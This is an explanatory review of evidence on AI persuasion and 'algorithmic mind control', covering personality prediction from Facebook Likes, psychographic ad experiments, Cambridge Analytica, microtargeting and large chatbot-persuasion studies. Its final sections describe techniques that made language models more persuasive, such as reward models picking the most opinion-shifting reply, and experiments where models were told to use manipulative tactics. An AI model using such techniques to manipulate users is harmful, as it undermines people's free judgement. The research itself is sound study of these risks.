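# Algorithmic mind control: what the evidence shows about personalised AI persuasion and emotion

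## What the mind-control claim says and how persuasion is measured

Algorithmic mind control is the idea that artificial intelligence could learn what moves each person, write content that produces a chosen feeling in that person, and so steer the emotions, beliefs and actions of whole populations. It builds on existing technologies. Advertising systems choose messages using data about the viewer. Social media feeds rank posts by predicted response. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a new message for every reader and respond to their replies. Some researchers and public figures think combining these technologies is a serious danger to personal freedom and democracy. Others think the effects measured so far are too small, too brief or too hard to deliver to count as mind control.

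### Where the claim comes from

People tried to control minds through mass media before AI. An essay from about 2021 by the Consilience Project recounts how, in October 1989, Soviet television broadcast sessions by the psychotherapist Anatoly Kashpirovsky in a failed attempt to hypnotise the population and calm political unrest. The essay argues that television was the wrong tool because broadcasters sent everyone the same programme, could not see how each viewer reacted, and lost their audience whenever people left the room. A smartphone travels with its owner, records what the owner does, and shows each person a different sequence of posts and advertisements, in front of friends and strangers whose approval matters to them.

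The essay concludes from this that social media have crossed from persuasion into coercion and that people now carry "mind control devices". Its standard is "undue influence", a legal term for situations in which someone is no longer choosing freely. The essay compares social media with the conditions that the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the psychologist Margaret Singer described after studying Chinese re-education camps and prisoners of the Korean War. These included control over a person's surroundings, rewards for conformity, slogans that shut down doubt, and a hidden agenda. The argument relies on resemblance and does not measure how much social media change anyone's beliefs. The camps also had powers that no app has. Lifton's prisoners were hungry, short of sleep and unable to leave.

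The fear of algorithmic mind control became concrete with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that gathered tens of millions of Facebook profiles, used them to predict personality, and claimed it could tell each voter whatever that voter would find most persuasive. *A Semi-Technical Investigation Into Whether Artificial Intelligence Can Control Our Minds (Yet)* (Svetlichnaya, 2020) points out that the company never offered public evidence that the method worked.

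The historian Yuval Noah Harari put the claim in its strongest form in a speech at Davos, which the World Economic Forum published as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020). He summarised it as B × C × D = AHH, meaning that knowledge of biology multiplied by computing power and data equals the "ability to hack humans". Hacking a person here means knowing their personality, fears and hopes better than they do, and using that knowledge to predict and manipulate their feelings and decisions. Harari said that neither the Gestapo nor the KGB had the biological knowledge, computing power or data to do this to millions of people, but that some governments and corporations soon would have all three.

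Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, made a more measured case. They define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. Ideas normally spread from person to person, but a system that talks to millions of people at once could change mass opinion quickly without that gradual spread. They add that AI might persuade better than a human because it can draft many replies and pick the most promising, never tires, and can draw on its conversations with everyone else. Its disadvantages are that it has no body or first-hand experience, and that many people distrust new technology.

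In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, collected reactions that ranged from "we are already at that point" to the view that such fears were misplaced. Researchers have since tested AI against skilled human persuaders and found the AI more persuasive (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). Outperforming people is a lower bar than mind control, because a persuader can beat every human rival and still move most listeners only a little.

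Altman's worry later shifted from deliberate campaigns to accidental persuasion. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), he imagined the whole world talking to one model that "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone planning it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people hard to persuade.

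### What would have to work

For the strongest version of the claim to be true, a system would have to succeed at each of these steps:

1. Infer something useful about a person, such as a personality trait, a value or a current mood.
2. Produce a message that suits this person better than a general message would.
3. Cause the intended emotion in the person who receives it.
4. Change a belief or an action through that emotion. Someone can feel angry or moved and still vote as before.
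5. Measure the response and use it to improve the next attempt. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop.
6. Reach a large number of people, and hold their attention against everything else competing for it.
7. Make the change last until it matters, for instance until election day. Burtell and Woodside take from the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues the warning that people can appear persuaded without any lasting change in behaviour.

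Errors accumulate along this chain. A system that misreads many people, and then writes messages that only sometimes produce the right feeling, will have little effect on how people vote or what they buy. Harari's formula has the same property because it multiplies its factors, so the result is close to zero if any one of them is.

Lesser harms require fewer steps than mind control does. A misleading argument can change minds without relying on a profile of the reader or a particular emotion, and a chatbot can encourage a false belief in one vulnerable person without reaching a whole population. Evidence against one step therefore weakens the mind-control claim but doesn't prove that AI persuasion is harmless.

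### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and control

Persuasion, in the broad sense now common in AI research, is any attempt to change what someone believes, feels or does by communicating with them, including through honest argument. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons they can assess. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes persuasion, which people can at least in theory resist, from coercion, which relies on threats or other incentives that a person cannot refuse.

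Control is stronger than persuasion or manipulation. A persuader can only make a belief, feeling or action more likely, while someone who controls a mind can choose one and reliably bring it about, even in a person who would otherwise resist.

These distinctions matter for reading the warnings. Harari imagines North Koreans wearing bracelets that detect anger during the leader's speech, so that the state can send the angry to a gulag. That would be a terrifying use of emotion detection, but it would make coercion more precise rather than persuade anyone. When the Consilience Project makes its charge of "coercion", it stretches the word to cover social pressure and design that captures attention.

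The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is harder to draw. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames clients about their bodies. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) argue that there may be no clear line, because a person can also mislead with true facts by choosing only the convenient ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, and also treats distinguishing it from legitimate influence as an open problem.

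An appeal to emotion is not in itself manipulative. Fear is a reasonable response to an accurate warning about lung cancer, and even The Consilience Project accepts that cigarette labels should frighten people. It objects when changing behaviour becomes more important than giving accurate information. On that view, a system that makes people afraid is manipulating them if the fear does not fit the facts.

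Most experiments measure how much people changed their position, but not how the system caused the change. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call their main outcome "persuasive efficacy" because a participant who changed position may have responded to a manipulative tactic, a sound argument or both.

### How to read a persuasive effect

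People change their minds for many reasons, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show what a message did. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to receive the message or join a control group, so that the groups differ on average only in what the researchers gave them. The persuasive effect is the average difference in outcome between the groups. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked British adults to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. They had a language model argue for a set position with some participants, and compared those participants' final answers with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

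The meaning of a measured effect depends on the control group. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read cards that also favoured one side. A result of zero would mean the AI was no more persuasive than the cards, which might themselves have persuaded people.

Suppose a campaign wants signatures on a petition. It sends a personalised message to 10,000 people chosen at random and an unrelated text to a control group of another 10,000. In the message group 300 people (3%) sign, compared with 200 (2%) in the control group. The campaign can correctly describe this result in four ways.

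| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 3% − 2% | 1 point |
| Relative increase | 1 ÷ 2 | 50% |
| Odds ratio | (300 ÷ 9,700) ÷ (200 ÷ 9,800) | 1.52 |
| Standardised effect | 0.01 ÷ 0.156 | 0.06 standard deviations |

The percentage-point difference is usually a safer guide to how much changed than the relative increase, which can look enormous when the starting figure is tiny. Personalised AI messages could raise signatures by half even though 99 people in 100 did what they would have done anyway. Svetlichnaya describes a study of banner advertisements in which targeting raised the chance of a click by 670%. But fewer than 1% of viewers click on such advertisements to begin with, so Svetlichnaya put the gain from the best targeting at about three extra clicks per thousand people.

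Sometimes a percentage compares one persuasive effect with another. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction did. The effects were 10.60 and 8.34 points on a scale of agreement. The better instruction therefore added a little over 2 points, which does not mean that 2% of people switched sides.

Odds ratios need the most care. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the petition example, a ratio of 1.52 meant a gain of one percentage point. If half of the control group had signed, almost the same ratio would mean a rise from 50% to 60%, ten times as many extra signatures. Wording also changes the impression a result gives. *Successive Training Stages and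 Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises an experiment by Salvi and colleagues as a 64.4% success rate for GPT-4 when it had personal information and an 81.2% rise in the odds of persuasion. A 64.4% success rate means odds of 64.4 to 35.6, or 1.81, which is 81% above even odds, so both figures describe about the same advantage over an even contest.

Researchers calculate a standardised effect by dividing the difference between the groups' average answers by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary. This lets them compare results from different scales. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would place the average person who received the message at about the 56th percentile of the control group.

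All these figures are uncertain. With 10,000 people in each group, the invented one-point effect has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.4 points. With 500 in each group, the interval would be about −0.9 to 2.9 points, and the same result could easily be due to chance.

An average effect of one percentage point is far from control, but it can matter. If ten million people responded as the test group did, the campaign would gain 100,000 signatures. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that harm may be slight for each person but large for a society. An average also doesn't show how the change is distributed. A shift of 2 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by 2, or that one person in 25 moved by 50 and the rest didn't change.

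However, professional campaigners already know how to persuade, so AI may add little to what they achieve, and messages from opposing sides may cancel out, as Jones and Bergen note. But they can cancel out only if opponents have comparable tools and reach. That would offer no protection in Altman's accidental scenario, where one widely used model pushes everyone in the same direction. People may also give a message less attention outside a paid study.

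### Liking a message, changing an attitude and acting

Studies of persuasion measure at least three different things. Perceived persuasiveness is how convincing people say a message was, attitude change is how far their views moved, and behaviour is what they then did. The evidence does not support assuming that a message people rate highly must also change their minds, or that a change of mind must lead to action.

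Campaign designers use ratings to choose between drafts because ratings are cheap to collect. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude, after correcting for measurement error. Perceived effectiveness therefore accounts for only about 17% of the variation in attitude. Even that may overstate how well ratings measure persuasion, because people who already agree with a message tend to find it convincing. The correlation can therefore arise even when the higher-rated of two messages changes no more minds than the other.

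People's feelings towards a persuader can also change without a matching change in what they do, so measuring empathy alone can make a chatbot look more persuasive than it is. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which changes to a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of the link between attitudes and behaviour. British adults talked to language models in conversations meant to persuade them to sign real petitions, which required entering a name and email address on a separate website. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject. In the second of two experiments, persuasive conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points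 and support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations. The approaches that most increased signing were not the ones that most increased support. The correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Giving people information about the issue was among the most effective ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures.

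With so few conditions to compare, only a strong correlation would have stood out from chance, and the eight strategies differed little in their effect on signing. The results therefore do not rule out a modest link between attitude change and signing. Hackenburg and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the two might differ. Attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did and so could act without changing their minds.

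In other fields, too, persuasion can show up in one measure but not another. Akbulut and colleagues had people choose between two invented health supplements after either talking to a model or reading cards. A model told to use manipulative tactics reversed more people's preferences than the cards did. The researchers found no significant difference in how many people then agreed to consult a health adviser or gave up part of their bonus to try the supplement. In a parallel task about investment funds, talking to the model did make people more willing to stake their bonus.

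## Inferring personality and matching advertisements to it

To match a message to someone's personality, an advertiser first has to estimate it, usually without asking. Psychologists often describe personality with five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). They measure these traits with questionnaires, but advertisers can't expect millions of people to fill one in before seeing an advertisement. In the early 2010s, researchers found that a computer could estimate some of the same scores from people's Facebook activity. That made it practical to try large-scale psychographic targeting, which selects messages by personality or values.

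### Predicting personality from Likes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had taken psychological tests on myPersonality, a Facebook app. The volunteers shared their test results, their profiles and their Likes, which show approval of pages about bands, brands, films and so on.

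The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, entering 1 where a person had liked a page and 0 otherwise. They then compressed the columns into 100 components, each a weighted combination of Likes that tend to occur together, and used regression to estimate how each component related to a trait. To check the predictions, they repeatedly fitted the model to nine-tenths of the volunteers and predicted the traits of the remaining tenth.

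Some of the most informative Likes had no obvious connection with the trait they predicted. "Thunderstorms" and "Curly Fries" were among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers classed as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so avoiding such groups would not have kept the information private.

The best-known results are the model's scores of 88% for distinguishing gay men from straight men and 85% for distinguishing Democrats from Republicans. Each score is the chance that the model would rank a pair correctly if given one randomly chosen person from each group. Picking individuals out of a whole population is harder, especially when one group is small, and only 4.3% of the men in the study counted as gay. Suppose a model labelled 80% of each group correctly, which is roughly what a score of 88% allows. Among 1,000 men, it would flag about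 34 of the 43 gay men but also about 191 of the 957 straight men, so only 15% of the men it flagged would be gay. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions could threaten someone's freedom or even life, whether or not they were correct.

The researchers' predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and between 0.17 and 0.30 for the other three personality traits and for satisfaction with life. Part of the error comes from the questionnaire, which had only 20 questions. When people took the openness test twice, their two scores correlated at 0.50. A person's Likes were therefore nearly as good a guide to their openness score as an earlier attempt at the same short test.

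Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, used a longer questionnaire of 100 questions and data from 86,220 volunteers. Predictions from Likes correlated with people's own answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for their Facebook friends' judgements. According to *Facebook's Infection*, a University of Cambridge news release about the study, the computer needed ten Likes to judge someone's personality more accurately than a work colleague could, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

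The comparison with spouses made the result famous, but it sets a modest standard. The human judges answered only ten questions about the person, and the researchers counted a judgement as accurate if it agreed with the person's description of themselves. Other studies have found weaker predictions. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier research. In one, the correlations between digital traces and the five traits ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. In the other, the average correlation was about 0.3.

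### Accuracy for one person and for a group

These correlations are easier to picture when converted into how often the model correctly places someone above or below average on a trait such as extraversion. The conversion assumes that predicted and true scores both follow bell curves.

| Prediction | Correlation | Placed on the correct side of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 50% |
| Average for digital traces in the second meta-analysis | 0.30 | 60% |
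| Extraversion from Likes, Kosinski and colleagues | 0.40 | 63% |
| Facebook friends, Youyou and colleagues | 0.49 | 66% |
| Likes, Youyou and colleagues | 0.56 | 69% |

Even the strongest of these predictions would put almost a third of people on the wrong side of the middle. Many of those people would be close to the middle, so the wrong label may matter little for them.

A model that predicts individuals' personalities poorly can still describe a group well. Suppose an advertiser uses a model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.40 with extraversion to select the tenth of the population with the highest predicted scores. That group would be about 0.7 standard deviations more extraverted than average, and if it had thousands of members, the advertiser could rely on that difference. But nearly a quarter of them would be less extraverted than average. An advertiser who buys views by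 the thousand may accept those errors, but they are a serious problem for the claim that a system knows what persuades each person.

Likes also accumulate over years, so they predict lasting traits better than passing moods. Kosinski and colleagues suggested this as a reason their model predicted life satisfaction poorly.

### What language models infer from text

Language models can attempt the same task using a person's writing, without first learning from thousands of completed questionnaires, which makes profiling much cheaper. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2024) gave people's Facebook status updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for scores on the five traits. The scores correlated with people's own answers at 0.29 on average, close to the figures for models trained for the purpose.

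Models were better at inferring plain facts than personality. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues found that language models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from Reddit users' comments with up to 85% accuracy. An advertiser may find these attributes more useful than a personality score. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, so both results may understate what is now possible. But a better model cannot recover information that someone's posts don't contain, and errors in the personality questionnaires will still lower its measured accuracy.

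*Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* tested models trained on human ratings of applicants' essays. The models' ratings correlated with those of research assistants at 0.74 on average and with those of admissions officers at 0.62. When several officers had read the same essay, their ratings correlated with one another at only 0.28, while the models' ratings correlated with theirs at 0.60. The models had evidently learned how officers tend to judge an essay, and applied that judgement more consistently than the officers did. Agreement between readers does not show whether the applicants really had the qualities being rated.

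### The Facebook advertising experiments

Most of the evidence that psychographic targeting changes behaviour comes from three Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) used them to promote consumer products, as described in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook let advertisers select people by their Likes but not by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to find Likes that were especially common among people who scored high or low on a trait. For example, "Making People Laugh" indicated extraversion and "Stargate" indicated introversion.

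This method was crude because a single Like was enough to put someone in an audience. In the first campaign, followers of the Likes used to target extraverts scored on average 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion, while followers of those used to target introverts scored only 0.20 below it. If scores among the supposed introverts varied as much as usual, about 42% of them were more extraverted than average. Matz and colleagues therefore argued that their results were a conservative estimate of the effect better profiles could have.

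The first campaign advertised a beauty retailer to British women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five advertisements for extraverts and five for introverts, and the researchers showed both sets to both audiences for a week. The second advertised a crossword app to Americans who were high or low in openness, again with every combination of advertisement and audience. The third advertised a puzzle game to an existing audience that the myPersonality data suggested was introverted. The researchers compared the company's usual text, which promised "intense action", with a gentler version: "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"

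| Product | Outcome | Tailored advertisement, per 100,000 people | Comparison advertisement, per 100,000 people | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Purchase | 15 | 10 | 54% |
| Crossword app | Installation | 661 | 507 | 30% |
| Puzzle game | Installation | 374 | 324 | 15% |

The 54% increase amounts to about five extra purchases for every 100,000 women reached. The campaign reached 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases. Matching had no effect on clicks in that campaign. The extraverted advertisements drew the most clicks when introverts saw them, but that combination produced the fewest purchases.

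In the crossword campaign, almost all of the benefit came from people low in openness. They installed the app more than twice as often after seeing the advertisement meant for them. People high in openness were slightly more likely to install it after seeing the advertisement meant for people low in openness, but this difference could have been due to chance.

### Did the advertisements work, or did Facebook choose different people?

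In a 2018 letter, *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the advertisements had not been randomly assigned. The researchers had chosen the audiences, but Facebook's software chose which members of each audience saw which advertisement. The people who saw a matching advertisement might therefore already have been more likely to buy.

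*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) explains how two advertisements aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people, a problem researchers call divergent delivery. Each time a user is due to see an advertisement, Facebook holds an automatic auction. The winner depends on how much each advertiser will pay and on a prediction of how likely the user is to respond. In the crossword campaign, one advertisement reached 18,210 people in the audience low in openness, and the other reached 8,926. The two groups could easily have differed, although the unequal numbers don't prove that they did.

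In their published reply, Matz and colleagues argued that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. The design of the first two campaigns gives this some support. If the software had simply found keener buyers for one advertisement, that advertisement should have done better with both audiences. To produce the same pattern as matching, the software would have had to find keener buyers specifically where advertisement and audience matched. That is still possible, because software that predicts individual responses could learn that a quiet advertisement appeals to one part of an audience and a lively one to another. The researchers' age adjustments would remove only part of any resulting difference in who saw each advertisement. With only 390 purchases among 3.1 million people, even a small difference of this kind could have had a large effect on the result.

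Later evidence shows the concern was realistic. Burtch and colleagues examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook. Differences between the audiences were statistically significant in 25% of comparisons, against about 5% expected by chance, and exceeded 0.2 standard deviations in 22%. Most of the researchers worked for Meta, and the team also included Gordon, who had signed the critical letter. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) warns advertisers that platform tests of competing advertisements don't support the same causal conclusions as randomised experiments.

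Meta's Lift tests avoid the problem. The company randomly assigns people to a group that can see a campaign or a control group that can't. Both groups go through the same auction, and the software withholds the advertisement from the control group at the last moment. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of imbalance across 3,204 of these tests. They also found none in 20 ordinary comparisons between campaigns with closely matched settings, though advertisers seldom match settings this closely.

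Advertisers may not care whether extra sales come from better wording or better selection of viewers, but the distinction matters for the mind-control claim because finding people who were already inclined to buy does not require changing anyone's mind. The distinction also raises doubts about how much a personality profile adds, since Meta already summarises each user's behaviour in 72 numbers for ranking advertisements, and those numbers can capture differences in how people respond without anyone naming a trait.

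### How to calculate the gain from targeting

Matz and colleagues' first two campaigns compared matching advertisements with mismatching ones. A real campaign has another option, which is to find the message that works best overall and send it to everyone. Targeting is worthwhile only if it beats that:

**Gain from targeting = average of each group's best message effect − effect of the single best message for everyone**

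Take two groups of equal size and two messages, whose effects are in points on an attitude scale.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A for everyone | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Message B for everyone | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| A for group 1, B for group 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Targeting moves people 3.5 points on average, but sending everyone message A moves them 3.0, so targeting adds 0.5 points. Comparing matched with mismatched messages would make the gain look much larger. If group 1 received B and group 2 received A, the average would be 1.5, and targeting would appear to add 2 points.

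Mistakes in profiling quickly reduce the gain. If the campaign misclassifies 20% of each group, group 1 moves by 3.4 points on average, because 80% of its members receive A and 20% receive B. Group 2 moves by 2.8 points. The overall average is 3.1, so the gain is only 0.1. At 25% misclassified, the gain is zero, and above that the campaign would do better to send everyone A.

The predictions from Likes and other digital traces in the earlier table would put 31% to 40% of people on the wrong side of the average. To bring that below 25%, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.71. The break-even point would differ for other messages. A campaign also need not act on every guess. Sending B to someone in group 2 gains 1 point over A, but sending it to someone in group 1 loses 3, so the campaign should send B only to people who are more than 75% likely to belong to group 2. With weak profiles,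 few people will qualify, and most will receive A anyway.

The same calculation changes the picture of the beauty campaign. These are the purchases per million women reached, with the two audiences counted equally in the average:

| Advertisements | Introverted audience | Extraverted audience | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted for everyone | 159 | 114 | 136 |
| Extraverted for everyone | 81 | 144 | 113 |
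| Matched to each audience | 159 | 144 | 151 |

Matching yields 15 more purchases per million than showing everyone the introverted advertisements. This 11% advantage is much smaller than the 54% advantage over mismatched advertisements. It is also uncertain, because it depends entirely on extraverts preferring the extraverted advertisements, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. In the crossword campaign, showing everyone the advertisement for people low in openness would have produced slightly more installations than matching, about 75 per 10,000 people compared with 72. Any bias in how Facebook delivered the advertisements would affect all of these figures.

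### Political microtargeting

Selling make-up or a crossword app is easier than changing someone's politics. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested microtargeting on policy questions in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They first tested many messages on survey participants and used machine learning to estimate which worked best for which kinds of people. They then ran a new experiment to see whether using those estimates to choose messages made them more persuasive.

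*Political micro-targeting*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes how the researchers randomly divided more than 5,000 people into four groups. The first was a control group. The second received messages chosen according to characteristics such as age, gender and party, the third received messages picked at random from the same set, and the fourth received the message that had done best overall in the earlier tests. The fourth group makes this a much fairer test than a comparison with mismatched messages, because it compares targeting with the best untargeted campaign.

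When all the messages concerned the same issue, Tappin and colleagues estimated that targeting was at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternatives. The advantage appeared mainly on immigration, one of the two issues they studied. It was smaller in a second study, where the campaign used targeting to choose which issue to raise with each person.

Using more personal data did not increase the advantage. The study's co-author David Rand told MIT News that targeting on one attribute worked as well as targeting on several, such as ideology, age and moral values. He also said, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", apparently using the word only for campaigns that combine many attributes. A likely reason is that each added attribute divides the people in the early tests into smaller groups. Three party labels give three groups, but adding two genders and four age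 bands gives 24. With an eighth as many people in each group on average, a campaign can easily mistake a chance result for evidence that a message suits that group.

Targeting works only if different people respond best to different messages. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) looked for such differences in responses to advertisements from the 2016 presidential election. They tested 49 advertisements in 59 randomised experiments with 34,000 people, running new experiments each week during the campaign. The average effects were small, and the researchers found little sign that this was because advertisements strongly attracted some people and strongly repelled others. Effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for people inside and outside battleground states. *Errata on Coppock,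 Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight errors in the paper but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

These results are more compatible with Tappin's than they seem. By 2016 most Americans had firm opinions about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so a single advertisement could do little to change them. People may be more open to persuasion on a particular immigration policy, and different arguments may suit different parties. Coppock and colleagues also compared broad categories of voter without sorting them by personality, so they could have missed some psychological differences.

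Experiments have found that matching political messages to personality gives them a small persuasive advantage. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* includes advertisements that language models had adapted to personality, which people rated for persuasiveness. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, researchers used real political advertisements from Facebook and showed some participants a pop-up warning about targeting. The matching advertisements kept their advantage despite the warning, so disclosure may offer limited protection even where the effect is small.

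### Cambridge Analytica and the 2016 election

Cambridge Analytica obtained its Facebook data through Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge. About 270,000 people installed his personality quiz app, and Facebook's rules at the time also allowed the app to collect information about their friends. Facebook later estimated that this had exposed up to 87 million profiles. Kogan's company passed its personality predictions to Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and then for Trump's.

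There is little evidence that Cambridge Analytica's personality profiles helped either Cruz or Trump. The New York Times reported in March 2017 that the Cruz campaign had found the company's models unreliable. In one early test, more than half of the Oklahoma voters identified by the company as Cruz supporters preferred someone else. The newspaper also reported that the company's executives conceded they had never used psychographics for Trump. The British data protection regulator, which seized the company's files, concluded in 2020 that the company had mostly used familiar methods and widely available technology, and that some of the company's own staff doubted the accuracy of its work. Collecting people's data without their consent was an abuse. But no one has published a test comparing voters who received the company's targeted messages with similar voters who didn't, so the effect of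 those messages on the election remains unknown.

A related allegation was that the company had profiled Americans to discourage some from voting. Matz and colleagues said it was uncertain whether those reports were true. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) later studied a wider set of advertisements that groups including Russia's Internet Research Agency ran during the 2016 campaign. Some called for a boycott of the election, while others gave false information about voting. About 13,500 Americans installed a tool that recorded the advertisements they saw over the last six weeks of the campaign. The researchers then checked official records to see which of them had voted.

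These advertisements disproportionately reached non-white voters in battleground-state counties where racial and ethnic minorities formed a majority. The Russian group had used Facebook interest categories such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." to find Black voters, which required no model of personality. After adjustment for 35 characteristics, turnout was 65.9% among people who had seen suppression advertisements and 67.8% among those who hadn't. The gap was much larger, at 17.3 points, among non-white voters in these battleground-state counties.

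The advertisements may not have caused these differences, because people were not randomly assigned to see them. Kim and colleagues argue that self-selection is ruled out because people see advertisements only when someone has targeted them. But delivery software also selects viewers by their past behaviour, and people who use Facebook more have more chances to see any advertisement. When the researchers compared the exposed group separately with people who had seen only other political advertisements and with people who had seen none, neither difference was statistically significant. Their estimate of 4.7 million lost votes also overstates what happened, because it applies the average difference to roughly the entire voting-age population, including people who never saw these advertisements.

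Aggarwal et al. (2023) ran a stronger test of digital advertising in the 2020 presidential election, randomly assigning two million voters. An eight-month campaign against Trump had no detectable effect on overall turnout. It raised turnout by an estimated 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump.

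## How much conversations with AI change minds, and why

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can respond to a person's questions and objections for as long as they keep talking. In experiments, these conversations have changed political opinions much more than advertisements usually do.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest set of experiments is the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid. Across all the chatbot versions tested, the average effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

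The researchers varied the chatbot in several ways to see what made it more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message it had written | 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a basic instruction | 2.3 |
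| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

The gain from conversation may come partly from length. People who talked to GPT-4.5 probably spent longer on the subject and read far more than 200 words, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the model responding to them.

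The researchers measured model size by the computing power used in training, since larger models need more. Among open models given the same conversational training, larger ones were reliably more persuasive. Among commercial models, differences in post-training seemed to matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, although the researchers believed both of those models were considerably larger. They thought the two versions of GPT-4o they tested were the same size, so they attributed the gap between them to changes in OpenAI's post-training, but they could not see what those changes were.

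Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this did not make them detectably more persuasive. A reward model worked better. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method therefore lets people who can't afford to train or run a large model build a strongly persuasive chatbot. It helped commercial models much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

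The eight prompting strategies came from research on how people persuade each other. Hackenburg and colleagues told some models only to be as persuasive as possible. They told others to supply facts and evidence, tell stories, show that similar people agreed, appeal to the person's moral values, argue as politicians do in parliamentary debates, or draw out the person's views before making a case (deep canvassing). A final group could use any of these strategies. Facts and evidence worked best. The second-best strategy beat the basic instruction by 1.4 points, while moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than it. Giving the models personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

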